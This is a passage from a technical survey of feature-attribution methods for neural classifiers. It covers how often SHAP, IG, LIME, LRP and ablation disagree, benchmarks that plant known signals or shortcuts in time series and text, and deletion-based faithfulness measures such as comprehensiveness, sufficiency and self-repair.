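$h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, $\bar h$ is the average state and $e_t$ is the embedding of the word at that position. Penalising conicity pushes the states away from their common direction, while tying keeps each state close to the embedding of its word.

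The tying penalty raised the average tau on every dataset, from 0.37–0.52 to 0.60–0.68 on the BiLSTM and from 0.15–0.18 to 0.24–0.36 on DistilBERT. The conicity penalty was less reliable. It raised the BiLSTM's tau from 0.37 to 0.77 on question types but slightly lowered tau on subjectivity. Neither penalty lowered test F1 by more than three points, partly because the researchers had chosen the strongest penalty that kept the drop in validation F1 within three points.

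The result fits the idea that mixing causes disagreement. A simpler reading is that tying makes the model more nearly additive, and SHAP, IG and ablation must agree when a model is additive. Either way, the penalty produces a different model, so it doesn't help anyone decide between conflicting explanations of a classifier already in use.

Jukić and colleagues also found, contrary to their expectations, that the methods agreed less on easy items. They grouped test items by how often the model classified them correctly over five epochs of training. The average r between methods was 0.24 to 0.34 on items that the model got right every time, and 0.36 to 0.50 on items that it got right two or three times. They suggest that easy texts contain so much evidence for the right class that small changes barely affect the output. Redundant words and near-certain probabilities also make the methods' results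 differ simply because their formulas differ.

### How many tokens to compare

Readers of an explanation mostly look at the top few words, so top-*k* overlap is a natural alternative to correlation. The result depends heavily on *k*, because larger selections overlap more by chance. In a sentence of 21 tokens, two random selections share 19% of their tokens on average at *k* = 4 and 52% at *k* = 11. The suitable *k* also depends on the task. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, set *k* to the average number of words annotators had marked, which was 3 for sentiment in SST-2 and 15 for grammatical errors in another dataset.

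In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) studied how *k* affects agreement between methods for DistilBERT on SNLI. For each token that at least one method ranked in its top *k*, they calculated the share of methods that did so, then averaged these shares. For two methods, this average equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Two lists with no tokens in common therefore score 0.5 rather than the zero a reader might expect.

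SHAP and LIME agreed most, especially at small *k*. Pairs that included gradient-times-input, or IG without its final multiplication by the embedding, agreed least, though their agreement rose with *k*. Kamp and colleagues also set *k* separately for each method and sentence, counting a token as important if its score was higher than both neighbours' scores and the sentence average. This selected an average of 4.5 tokens for SHAP and 7.3 for IG, while human annotators selected about 4. Compared with fixed values of *k* from 1 to 5, it improved agreement by at most 0.10 for gradient-times-input and 0.04 for IG. It brought no improvement over fixed values above 5.

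*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, examines which kinds of words each method puts in its top four. Gradient-times-input and both versions of IG chose a punctuation mark about one time in ten. Nearly every sentence in the data ends with a full stop, so the model could hardly use it to tell the classes apart. The researchers suspect that these methods find the right region of the sentence but miss the exact token. In one example, 12 of 13 tokens appeared in at least one method's top four, but most methods had marked some part of the same two verb phrases.

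Comparing phrases instead of tokens raised agreement. Part of that increase is automatic, because 24 tokens form only about 15 phrases, which leaves fewer units to choose from. But a disagreement between "are" and "standing", which belong to the same phrase, is harmless for a reader who wants to know which phrase mattered.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Two explanations can also differ because they describe two different models. Many models can perform equally well on a task but solve it in different ways, which is called the Rashomon effect. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) separated this effect from disagreement between methods. They trained 20 BiLSTMs on AG News with the same data in the same order, varying only the initial parameters. The models' accuracy averaged 0.91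 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and their output probabilities were nearly identical. For comparison, the researchers trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets.

Müller and colleagues first ran each method repeatedly on the same model. KernelSHAP was very unstable with few samples. On AG News, the average distance between two runs was in the tens of thousands or higher with 25 to 100 samples, although the scores explain a probability between 0 and 1. On tabular data, 25 samples gave usable scores for 16 inputs, but even 50 did not for 34 inputs, so the regression seems to break down when samples do not clearly outnumber inputs. Müller and colleagues note that Captum's default for KernelSHAP was 25 samples. They used 300 for their later comparisons, but the distance between runs on AG News was still 0.95, so some of the apparent disagreement with KernelSHAP there is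 noise.

The same method usually gave very different explanations for different models, even though the models' outputs were nearly identical. A saved explanation is therefore unreliable once developers retrain the model, even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

The final analysis ordered the pairs of methods within each model, from the pair that agreed most to the pair that agreed least. On AG News, the average tau between two models' orders was 0.67 when agreement was measured by overlap in the top 11 words. But this average includes only statistically significant correlations, which with ten pairs of methods excludes values between roughly −0.5 and 0.5, so the true consistency is probably lower. No pair of methods disagreed most on every dataset and measure, so a finding such as "IG and LIME disagree" needs support from more than one trained model.

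Explanations of transformers are also sensitive to randomness in training. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model similar to BERT, 200 times to distinguish news from opinion articles. They explained the models with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed. Models with statistically equivalent accuracy gave different explanations of the same article. A logistic regression on 19 linguistic features was slightly less accurate, but training it always produced the same model and therefore the same explanation.

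How much the explanations vary depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026), one class of sentences always contained the name "John" and the other "James". A hundred equally accurate models gave almost identical explanations. When a random word replaced "James", only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Token scores cannot highlight an absent word, and the average correlation with the mean explanation fell to about 0.7 for that class.

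Attention is no more stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten variants of a transformer by slightly perturbing its parameters. The variants' attention rankings of tokens had a mean Spearman's rho of 0.64, measured on only ten sentences. Explanations can differ even more between different kinds of model. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used large language models to classify rows of financial tables and compared their SHAP values with those of LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. The SHAP values agreed on the direction of a feature's effect only 50% to 60% of the time. SHAP can still be right about both models, because they may use the same feature in opposite ways.

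### Recent results on larger transformers

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods with leave-one-out on BERT, which has twice as many layers as DistilBERT. Leave-one-out here means masking each token in the attention layers and measuring the change in the class score before the softmax. Agreement with each method is measured by Pearson's r, averaged over the test sentences.

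| Method | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The last two methods, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, are versions of LRP that treat attention differently. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and half to the value vectors, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the value vectors. AttnLRP's scores, like DeepSHAP's, depend on the order in which the network carries out its multiplications.

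You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's error to the softmax. AttnLRP's softmax rule relies on a linear approximation around the current weights, which is inaccurate for a change as large as removing a whole token. When they replaced this rule with CP-LRP's, one layer at a time, the correlation with leave-one-out improved most in the middle and later layers.

This does not make CP-LRP the better explanation in general, because You et al. used leave-one-out as the ground truth, and leave-one-out underrates redundant words. Long reviews are repetitive, which may be why CP-LRP's advantage almost disappears on IMDb. The IG scores also call for caution. You et al. rescaled each explanation to sum to one, which reverses the sign of every score when the original total is negative. That could pull an average correlation towards zero.

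Agreement can be much higher when the methods have less of the network to explain. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) ranked 116 internal features of a language model instead of tokens. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small classifier used them to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences. The rankings from SHAP, IG and a second gradient-based method correlated at a Spearman's rho of 0.42 to 0.80. This is well above most of the DistilBERT scores, even allowing for the difference between rho and tau.

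*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compares the top 20 tokens from SHAP, LIME, single-token ablation, gradient-times-input and gradient-weighted attention on a model with about 400 million parameters. The model assigned medical abstracts to five disease categories without any training on them, by predicting which category description followed from the text.

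The mean Jaccard index over all pairs of methods was 0.27, so two methods typically shared eight or nine of their 20 tokens, far more than chance would produce in a long abstract. The index was highest for SHAP and LIME (0.31) and lowest for SHAP and gradient-weighted attention (0.19). In the cancer abstract, all five methods selected "metastatic".

The paper also reports that the methods agree more on categories the model predicts better. The index was 0.33 for cancer, where the model recognised 86% of abstracts, and 0.17 for general pathological conditions, where it recognised 6%. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues suggest using agreement as a sign of whether a prediction is reliable. But they measured it on only one correctly classified abstract per category, so the difference may be due to those particular texts. Jukić and colleagues, who used whole test sets, found lower agreement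 on the items that their models classified most reliably. Until a larger study settles the matter, the level of agreement between methods is not a reason to trust or distrust a prediction.

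## Experiments where the informative inputs are known

When two methods disagree, comparing them cannot show which one is wrong. In an example from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), BERT classified a sentence from a film review that contained the word "eastwood". The size of the gradient ranked that word highest, gradient-times-input and LIME ranked it lowest, and IG ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspects the model associates certain names with a class learns little from these four explanations.

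In experiments with planted signals, researchers build data in which only certain inputs carry information about the class, train a classifier on it, and check whether each explanation method gives those inputs the highest scores. Precision is the share of highlighted inputs that are informative, and recall is the share of informative inputs that the method highlights.

The weakness of this design is that a model need not use every informative input. Suppose 875 independent inputs all average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one input identifies the class 84% of the time, and the sign of the sum of any nine does so 99.9% of the time, so a network could ignore the other 866. A faithful method would then highlight only nine inputs and have a recall of 1%, so low recall may be due to the model rather than the method. Low precision is stronger evidence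 against the method, because uninformative inputs can't help the model, although a trained network usually gives them some small weight.

### Planted signals in time series

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated 70 synthetic datasets. Each record has 50 features over 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. Seven random processes generate the background, from Gaussian noise to periodic and autoregressive series, and ten designs determine which cells are informative. In most designs, the researchers added 1 to the informative cells in the positive class and subtracted 1 from them in the negative class.

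The informative cells form a block that either stays in the middle of the record or moves from record to record. A normal block covers more than 35% of the cells, and a small one covers less than 10%. In the "rare time" datasets, most features are informative but only during a short window, while in the "rare feature" datasets, a few features are informative most of the time. In both, less than 5% of the cells are informative. In two further designs, the class depends on the block's position rather than its values.

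Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention (which can attend to inputs from several time steps at once), a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%. They explained the networks' predictions with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), IG, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP, a sampling estimate of Shapley values, and three kinds of ablation: replacing single features, replacing contiguous regions and shuffling values between records. They did not test attention weights as explanations.

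To evaluate a method, they masked the highest-scoring cells until these accounted for 10% of the total attribution, then 20%, and so on. They filled the masked cells with new values from the original background process, so the network still saw the kind of data it had been trained on. At each level they recorded the accuracy and two weighted measures,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_{S\cap I}R}{\sum_{S}R},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\sum_{S\cap I}R}{\sum_{I}R},$$

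where $R$ is a cell's score, $S$ the set of masked cells and $I$ the set of informative cells. This recall is lenient. An informative cell with a score of zero adds nothing to either sum, so a method loses nothing by missing it completely. That protects methods from blame for cells the network ignores, but it also hides genuine misses.

Precision and recall depended more on the architecture than on the method, and no method was clearly better than the others. On the LSTM, masking the cells that a method ranked highest lowered accuracy no faster than masking them in random order. A user who finds IG's explanations of a recurrent network poor may therefore gain little by switching to SHAP.

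The methods generally found the right time steps but did not isolate the right features within them. They highlighted almost all 50 features of an informative time step, whatever their values, so recall for features was very high and precision very low. In the hospital record, this would mean identifying hour 3 without singling out lactate.

Rearranging the data could remove the error. Ismail and colleagues gave a temporal convolutional network images of handwritten digits arranged as 28 features over 28 steps, as 2 features over 392 steps, and as a single series of 784 steps. The explanations were clear for the single series and poor for the other two arrangements. An ordinary image network, which treated the whole record as a picture, also gave accurate explanations of the synthetic data. The attribution formulas did not change, so the way the network processes time and features must contribute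 to the failure. Ismail and colleagues do not identify the exact mechanism, and they warn against treating time series as images in general because this can make the classifier less accurate.

### Accuracy drops that reward the wrong method

In this benchmark, the methods whose top-ranked inputs caused the steepest drops in accuracy when removed usually had the lowest precision and recall. This conflicts with the common assumption that a steeper drop indicates a better explanation. On the temporal convolutional network with a fixed block, for example, accuracy fell faster for SmoothGrad than for DeepSHAP, but SmoothGrad had the lower precision.

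The masking rule may be partly responsible. When a method spreads its scores over many cells, many must be removed to reach 10% of the total attribution, which lowers accuracy even if the ranking is poor. Only a few need to be removed when a method gives a few cells very high scores. Whatever the cause, the result is a warning for studies of ordinary data, where a drop in accuracy is often the only test available.

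### Temporal saliency rescaling

Because the methods were better at finding time steps than features, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their temporal saliency rescaling works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the attributions $R_{i,s}(X)$ for every feature $i$ and time step $s$ of the record $X$.
2. Set all features at time step $t$ to zero, compute the attributions again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole record. This sum is the time score,
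$$\Delta_t=\sum_{i,s}\bigl|R_{i,s}(X)-R_{i,s}(X_{\setminus t})\bigr|.$$
3. Repeat this for every time step and keep those whose time score exceeds a threshold.
4. At each remaining time step, set one feature at a time to zero and compute a feature score in the same way. Features at the other time steps get zero.
5. Multiply each cell's time score by its feature score.

The procedure resembles ablation, but it measures the change in the explanation rather than in the model's output. The results have no sign and don't add up to the prediction, so applying the procedure to IG or SHAP loses completeness.

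The table gives the results for the temporal convolutional network. Precision and recall are areas under their curves over all masking levels. A smaller area under the accuracy curve means that accuracy drops faster as masking increases.

| Method | Fixed block: precision | Recall | Accuracy area | Moving block: precision | Recall | Accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.9 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.4 |
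| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.0 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.9 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.3 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.1 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.2 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.0 |

Rescaling improved the plain gradient on every measure and put it ahead of DeepSHAP, although precision stayed low. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad or GradientSHAP. Both add random noise, so their scores change between runs even when nothing is masked, and the rescaling formula counts those changes as importance.

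The main drawback is the amount of computation. A record with 50 time steps and 50 features needs 2,550 sets of attributions if every time step passes the threshold, and 300 if only a tenth do. A faster variant masks each time step once and each feature once, so it needs only 100. It scores each cell by multiplying the score of its time step by the score of its feature, so the high scores always form a grid. That suits a benchmark whose signals are rectangular blocks, but it would fit badly if lactate mattered only in hour 1 and blood pressure only in hour 3.

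### Training a network to be easier to explain

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, changed the training of the network instead of the explanation. For each training example $X$, their procedure finds the $k$ inputs with the smallest gradients and replaces them. In time series, the replacements are random values from the feature's range. In text, the procedure overwrites each of these words with a preceding word that has a larger gradient. The training loss then includes a penalty if the altered example $\tilde X$ changes the output:

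$$\mathcal L\bigl(f(X),y\bigr)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the usual classification loss and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two output distributions differ. The penalty pushes the network to stop responding to inputs it hardly uses, so their gradients become less noisy.

The procedure raised the precision and recall of explanations for multivariate time series. It also improved explanations from other gradient-based methods, although only plain gradients guide the training. It made recurrent networks easier to explain by reducing what the paper calls vanishing saliency. Training needs twice the memory and takes longer. One image classifier took about two and a half hours to train, compared with about 47 minutes for normal training.

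Like Jukić and colleagues' penalties, this produces a different network, so it can't explain one already in use. The trained network may also rely on fewer inputs, which is a drawback if several sensors are supposed to back each other up.

### Planted shortcuts in text

Text needs a different design, because nobody can generate realistic reviews in which only chosen words carry the sentiment. Bastings and colleagues instead planted artificial shortcuts in real datasets. They used film reviews from SST-2 and IMDb and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and tested three kinds of shortcut:

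- A single token determines the label: "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- The same tokens determine the label, but only if a special context token also appears in the text.
- Both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token shortcuts imitate a known problem with sentiment classifiers trained on IMDb. These classifiers learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which the "3" alone does not indicate sentiment, and largely ignore the rest of the review.

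To create each example, the researchers drew a real text at random, inserted the shortcut tokens at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that a single token would not reliably predict the label.

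They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test sets in which only the shortcut predicted the label, every model trained with shortcuts was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. A model that ignored the planted tokens could not have passed the shortcut test, so these experiments largely avoid the weakness of the time series experiments.

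The checks are less conclusive for the two-token shortcuts. Every text in the context-token test set contains the context token, so a model that reacted to "#0" or "#1" alone would also score 100%. The altered original texts discourage this during training, but the test accuracy doesn't rule it out.

In the table, precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranked first, or in the top two when a pair was planted. The figures are averages over the three datasets. IG explains the class score before it is converted to a probability, and LIME uses 3,000 altered texts per explanation.

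| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| IG, unknown-word (LSTM) or mask (BERT) baseline | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
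| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The ranking of the methods almost reverses between the two models. Gradient length, the simplest method in the table, was the worst on the LSTM and the best on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. LIME was the only method that did fairly well on both. A recommendation based on one architecture may be wrong for another. A recommendation based on an easy shortcut may also be wrong for harder ones. Gradient-times-input found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 on IMDb when the label also depended on a context token.

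The length of the gradient vector identified BERT's shortcuts almost without error, even though it has no sign and does not measure a contribution to the output. Plain gradients did similarly well at identifying the relevant inputs in Koenen and Wright's simulations. But averaging the vector's coordinates instead of taking its length lowered the precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, because positive and negative coordinates cancel.

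IG on BERT was just as sensitive to the baseline. On SST-2 with the order shortcut, its precision was 0.71 with a mask token as the baseline and 0.14 with a padding token. Using 1,000 integration steps instead of 100 made little difference. The padding baseline that Neely and colleagues used may therefore have contributed to IG's low agreement with other methods on DistilBERT.

Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once and did not test SHAP or attention weights. Their planted tokens were unusually easy to find, since they occurred nowhere else and predicted the label perfectly. Missing them is therefore a serious weakness in a method, though a method could pass this test and still miss a natural shortcut. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) introduces a method for detecting shortcuts and compares it with IG and LIME. The method locates the attention heads that respond to a shortcut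 and splits their output into scores for each token.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Baer (2026) reports in *xaitimesynth* that each study that plants signals in time series builds its data from scratch. Baer's software package adds a localised signal to a background series and automatically records the signal's position, which should make results easier to compare. Many benchmarks currently come from researchers who are also proposing a method, and the planted signals tend to resemble what that method is designed to find.

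*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) computes Shapley values for blocks, each covering a group of related variables over a stretch of time. The synthetic records have 12 variables over 100 time steps, divided into four groups of variables and five time segments. One or two of the resulting 20 blocks determine the target, and in one version other blocks contain correlated patterns that have no effect on the target. The score is the number of cells that are both highlighted and informative, divided by the number that are highlighted, informative or both.

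| Method | What receives a Shapley value | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Single cells | 0.080 |
| TimeSHAP | Time steps | 0.081 |
| WindowSHAP | Fixed windows | 0.085 |
| TSHAP | Sliding windows | 0.085 |
| SequenceSHAP | Subsequences | 0.324 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | Variable groups over time segments | 0.403 |

Kim and Park acknowledge that the data may favour their method, since the planted signals have exactly the shape of its blocks. If all blocks are the same size, each covers 3 variables over 20 time steps, so a method that gives all 12 variables the same score at each step could not exceed 0.25 even if it found those 20 steps perfectly. TimeSHAP's 0.081 is well below that limit, so the mismatch in shape doesn't explain its whole shortfall. KernelSHAP has a different handicap, because it has to spread the same number of model runs as the other methods over 1,200 cells.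 Müller and colleagues had already found its estimates unstable when samples do not clearly outnumber inputs.

Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, used four synthetic datasets with series of 800 time steps. The class depends on either how often a short pattern occurs or which type of pattern occurs. The patterns have the same amplitude as their surroundings or a higher one. The CoLaX method learns typical short patterns, uses the whole series to select the relevant occurrences, and computes Shapley values for those segments. All the classifiers were transformers. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the time steps.

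CoLaX averaged 0.888, compared with 0.685 for ShapeX, an earlier pattern-based method, and 0.314 for IG. IG did worst when the type of pattern mattered and the amplitudes were equal. It scored 0.147 there, just above the lowest score of any method, 0.139.

These datasets also favour the winning method, CoLaX. It builds on ShapeX, and the datasets come from ShapeX's developers. Both methods highlight whole segments, and the ground truth also marks whole segments. IG scores each time step separately, so it can lose points for uneven scores within a pattern it has found. Classes that depend on how many times a pattern occurs are also a problem, because part of the evidence for the class with fewer occurrences is the absence of a pattern, which no time step can represent.

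Without the component that processes the whole series, CoLaX lost its lead on one of the counting datasets, where its score fell from 0.933 to 0.290, below IG's 0.363. On real electrocardiograms, with reference regions based on medical knowledge, CoLaX scored 0.741 and ShapeX 0.723, a much smaller gap than on the synthetic data. IG scored only 0.418, which suggests that its weakness in these experiments is not just a product of the synthetic data.

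*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores named regions of a signal together with inputs that don't change over time, such as a patient's age. In its main configuration, GRAIL receives the region boundaries in advance. On synthetic data, where these boundaries match the planted signals, this raised its area under the precision–recall curve from 0.542 to 0.606. GRAIL also ranked first in a synthetic test that removed evidence the way GRAIL does, but IG ranked first when the researchers removed it in a simpler way.

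One of GRAIL's synthetic datasets includes three inputs outside the time series, designed to be a shortcut to the class, an informative input and an irrelevant input. Their average scores matched these roles at 0.50, 0.39 and 0.06 respectively, and the last was within sampling error of zero. But the irrelevant input's average absolute score was 0.25. Its positive and negative scores cancelled out over 30 records, while in a typical single explanation it appeared about half as important as the shortcut. A method's average scores can therefore match the inputs' known roles while its individual explanations mislead readers.

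Menadjiev and colleagues also show why a planted signal is a better standard than an expert's expectation. They trained a classifier to detect a thickened heart muscle from electrocardiograms and each patient's age and sex. Cardiologists detect this condition mainly from the large spike known as the QRS complex. Among 40 recordings, age had the highest score in 62.5%, and GRAIL ranked the QRS complex first in only 32.5%, down from 57.5% when age and sex were not among the scored inputs. Changing only the patient's age to a typical value shifted the log-odds of the prediction by 1.15 on average, so the classifier relied on age. A benchmark that counted only the QRS complex as correct would have marked the explanations that ranked age first as wrong.

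## Removing inputs from a trained model

Outside synthetic data, nobody knows in advance which inputs a classifier relies on. To check an explanation on ordinary data, researchers usually remove the inputs it ranks highest and measure how far the model's output changes. This works with any method that produces a ranking and needs no human annotations. But the test is a form of ablation and shares its weaknesses, and a method that does well with one replacement value for the removed inputs may do badly with another.

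### The test step by step

1. Rank the inputs of one record by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked input with a baseline value, then the two highest, and so on.
3. After each replacement, run the model again and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
4. Repeat the procedure with the inputs in random order and compare the results.

The deletion curve plots the model's output against the number of inputs removed. A good ranking of the inputs makes the curve fall faster than a random ranking does, so the area under the curve is smaller.

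Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define the two most common scores with a single formula. For an order $r$ of the $N$ inputs, the average drop in output is

$$D(r)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[F(x)-F(x_{\setminus r_{1:i}})\bigr],$$

where $x_{\setminus r_{1:i}}$ is the record without the first $i$ inputs in that order. Comprehensiveness is the average drop when the highest-ranked inputs go first, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the average drop when the lowest-ranked inputs go first. Lower is better here, because removing unimportant inputs should leave the output alone.

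Edin and colleagues illustrate the scores with the linear model $0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$. With every input at 1 and a baseline of 0, each input's contribution is its weight. The table shows the output as inputs are removed in the order given by a perfect explanation, alongside the average over all possible orders.

| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | All four | Average drop |
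|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 (comprehensiveness) |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Lowest first | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 (sufficiency) |

If every removal counts as a step of equal width, the area under the deletion curve is the average of the outputs after each removal. For the top row, this area is 0.25, which equals the original output minus the comprehensiveness. Studies of time series often report the degradation score, which is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency and is also 0.25 here. Some also use an insertion curve, which starts from the replacement values and restores the inputs in ranked order, so a larger area is better.

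The test needs a random order for comparison. In the example, the random order already produces an average drop of 0.625, so a comprehensiveness of 0.65 would be barely better than chance. Fan and colleagues included a random ranking when they compared methods on hospital records across nine combinations of model and task. They scored each method by its comprehensiveness times one minus its sufficiency. IG and KernelSHAP beat the random ranking in all nine combinations, while DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than it in three.

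The scores also depend on the model, even when the explanation is perfect. Edin and colleagues' second linear model has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Its output is again 1.0, but the correct ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 and a sufficiency of 0.35. Both scores improve only because this model's weight is concentrated on fewer inputs. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading machine learning venues that had compared such scores across models.

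### Interpreting a drop, or the lack of one

If the output falls, it depends on the removed inputs under the replacement used, because the original and modified records are otherwise identical. The model may still use those inputs even if the output does not fall.

Redundancy can give an important input a leave-one-out score of zero. Removing inputs cumulatively reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Edin and colleagues compare two models with four inputs. The first outputs 0.7 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, plus 0.3 if $x_3$ or $x_4$ is present. The second adds the same amounts only if both inputs in a pair are present. The best possible removal order has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 on the first model and 0.925 on the second. A random order averages 0.83 on the second model, which is higher than the best order can score on the first, where the inputs are redundant.

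Saturation can also hide an input's effect. The probability curve flattens near 1, so removing an input that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers a probability of 0.998 only to 0.982. Measuring the change in log-odds avoids this problem.

### Self-repair

The rest of the network can also compensate for a removal, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in several language models after removing single attention heads, using text from the models' whole training distribution. One cause is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. Removing one head's contribution tends to shrink the vector, so normalisation enlarges the remaining contributions.

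*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) identifies another cause in the softmax of the attention layer. In its example, three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Suppressing the first position's attention score, the number that enters the softmax, moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both scores are suppressed, which moves the weight to the third position.

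Gradients miss the effect as well. If $a_j$ is the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight after the softmax and $z$ the model's output, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k),\qquad g_j=\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}.$$

When all the positions with substantial weight affect the output equally, the differences $g_j-g_k$ vanish, and so does the gradient. A gradient near zero therefore does not independently confirm an ablation score near zero, because both measures may miss the same influence.

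Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most influential 1% of attention weights in several language models. They counted a case when at least two positions had a weight above 0.01 and nearly equal effects on the output. Every text contained some, and the average per text ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, suppressing the two largest scores together consistently changed the output more than the sum of the changes from suppressing each one alone. The counts depend on thresholds chosen for convenience, so they do not measure how much self-repair matters overall.

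These experiments suppressed attention scores inside the network, whereas removing a word changes many scores at once. If earlier layers have copied one word's information to two positions, removing the word removes both copies, and the output can fall as expected. But if two different words carry the same information, the softmax can hide the loss of either one. Self-repair in attention should therefore affect input removal most when the text itself is redundant.

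Results from the same paper suggest that the softmax effect on word rankings is often small. Its method, GIM, corrects gradients for several kinds of interaction, including those in the softmax and in layer normalisation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, leaving out the softmax correction changed comprehensiveness by at most 0.06 across five models. Leaving out the normalisation correction lowered it by 0.22 to 0.33 in four of them. The softmax correction mattered more in some cases, such as hate speech detection with one Qwen model, where leaving it out lowered comprehensiveness from 0.63 to 0.50.

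Fan and colleagues suggest that self-repair explains why DeepLIFT did worse than a random ranking in three combinations, all involving models with attention. They did not test this, and GIM itself did worse than the random ranking in two of the nine combinations.

### Records unlike any in training

A drop in the output can also be a reaction to the replacement. When a stretch of an electrocardiogram becomes zero, the signal jumps at both edges of the gap, and a network that looks for sharp spikes may respond to the jumps. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, raise this objection to filling with zeros or averages. They instead connect the two ends of the gap with a straight line:

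$$B_t=X_{\text{start}}+\frac{t-t_{\text{start}}}{t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{start}}}\,(X_{\text{end}}-X_{\text{start}}).$$

Every common method of replacing removed values can produce unrealistic inputs. Linear interpolation, for example, fills a four-hour gap between heart rates of 90 and 102 with 93, 96 and 99, which is plausible for hourly readings. In an electrocardiogram, though, a straight line in place of a heartbeat is itself abnormal.

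| Replacement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Simple and repeatable | Can be an impossible value, and creates jumps |
| Average | Typical value for each input | The average of many records may resemble none of them |
| Values from other records (permutation) | Each value is real | The combination may be impossible |
| Mask token | Familiar to models pretrained with masking | Some models have no such token |
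| Straight line | No jumps | Removes the signal's natural variation |
| Realistic resampling | Aims to keep the whole record plausible | Needs a second model, whose errors affect the result |

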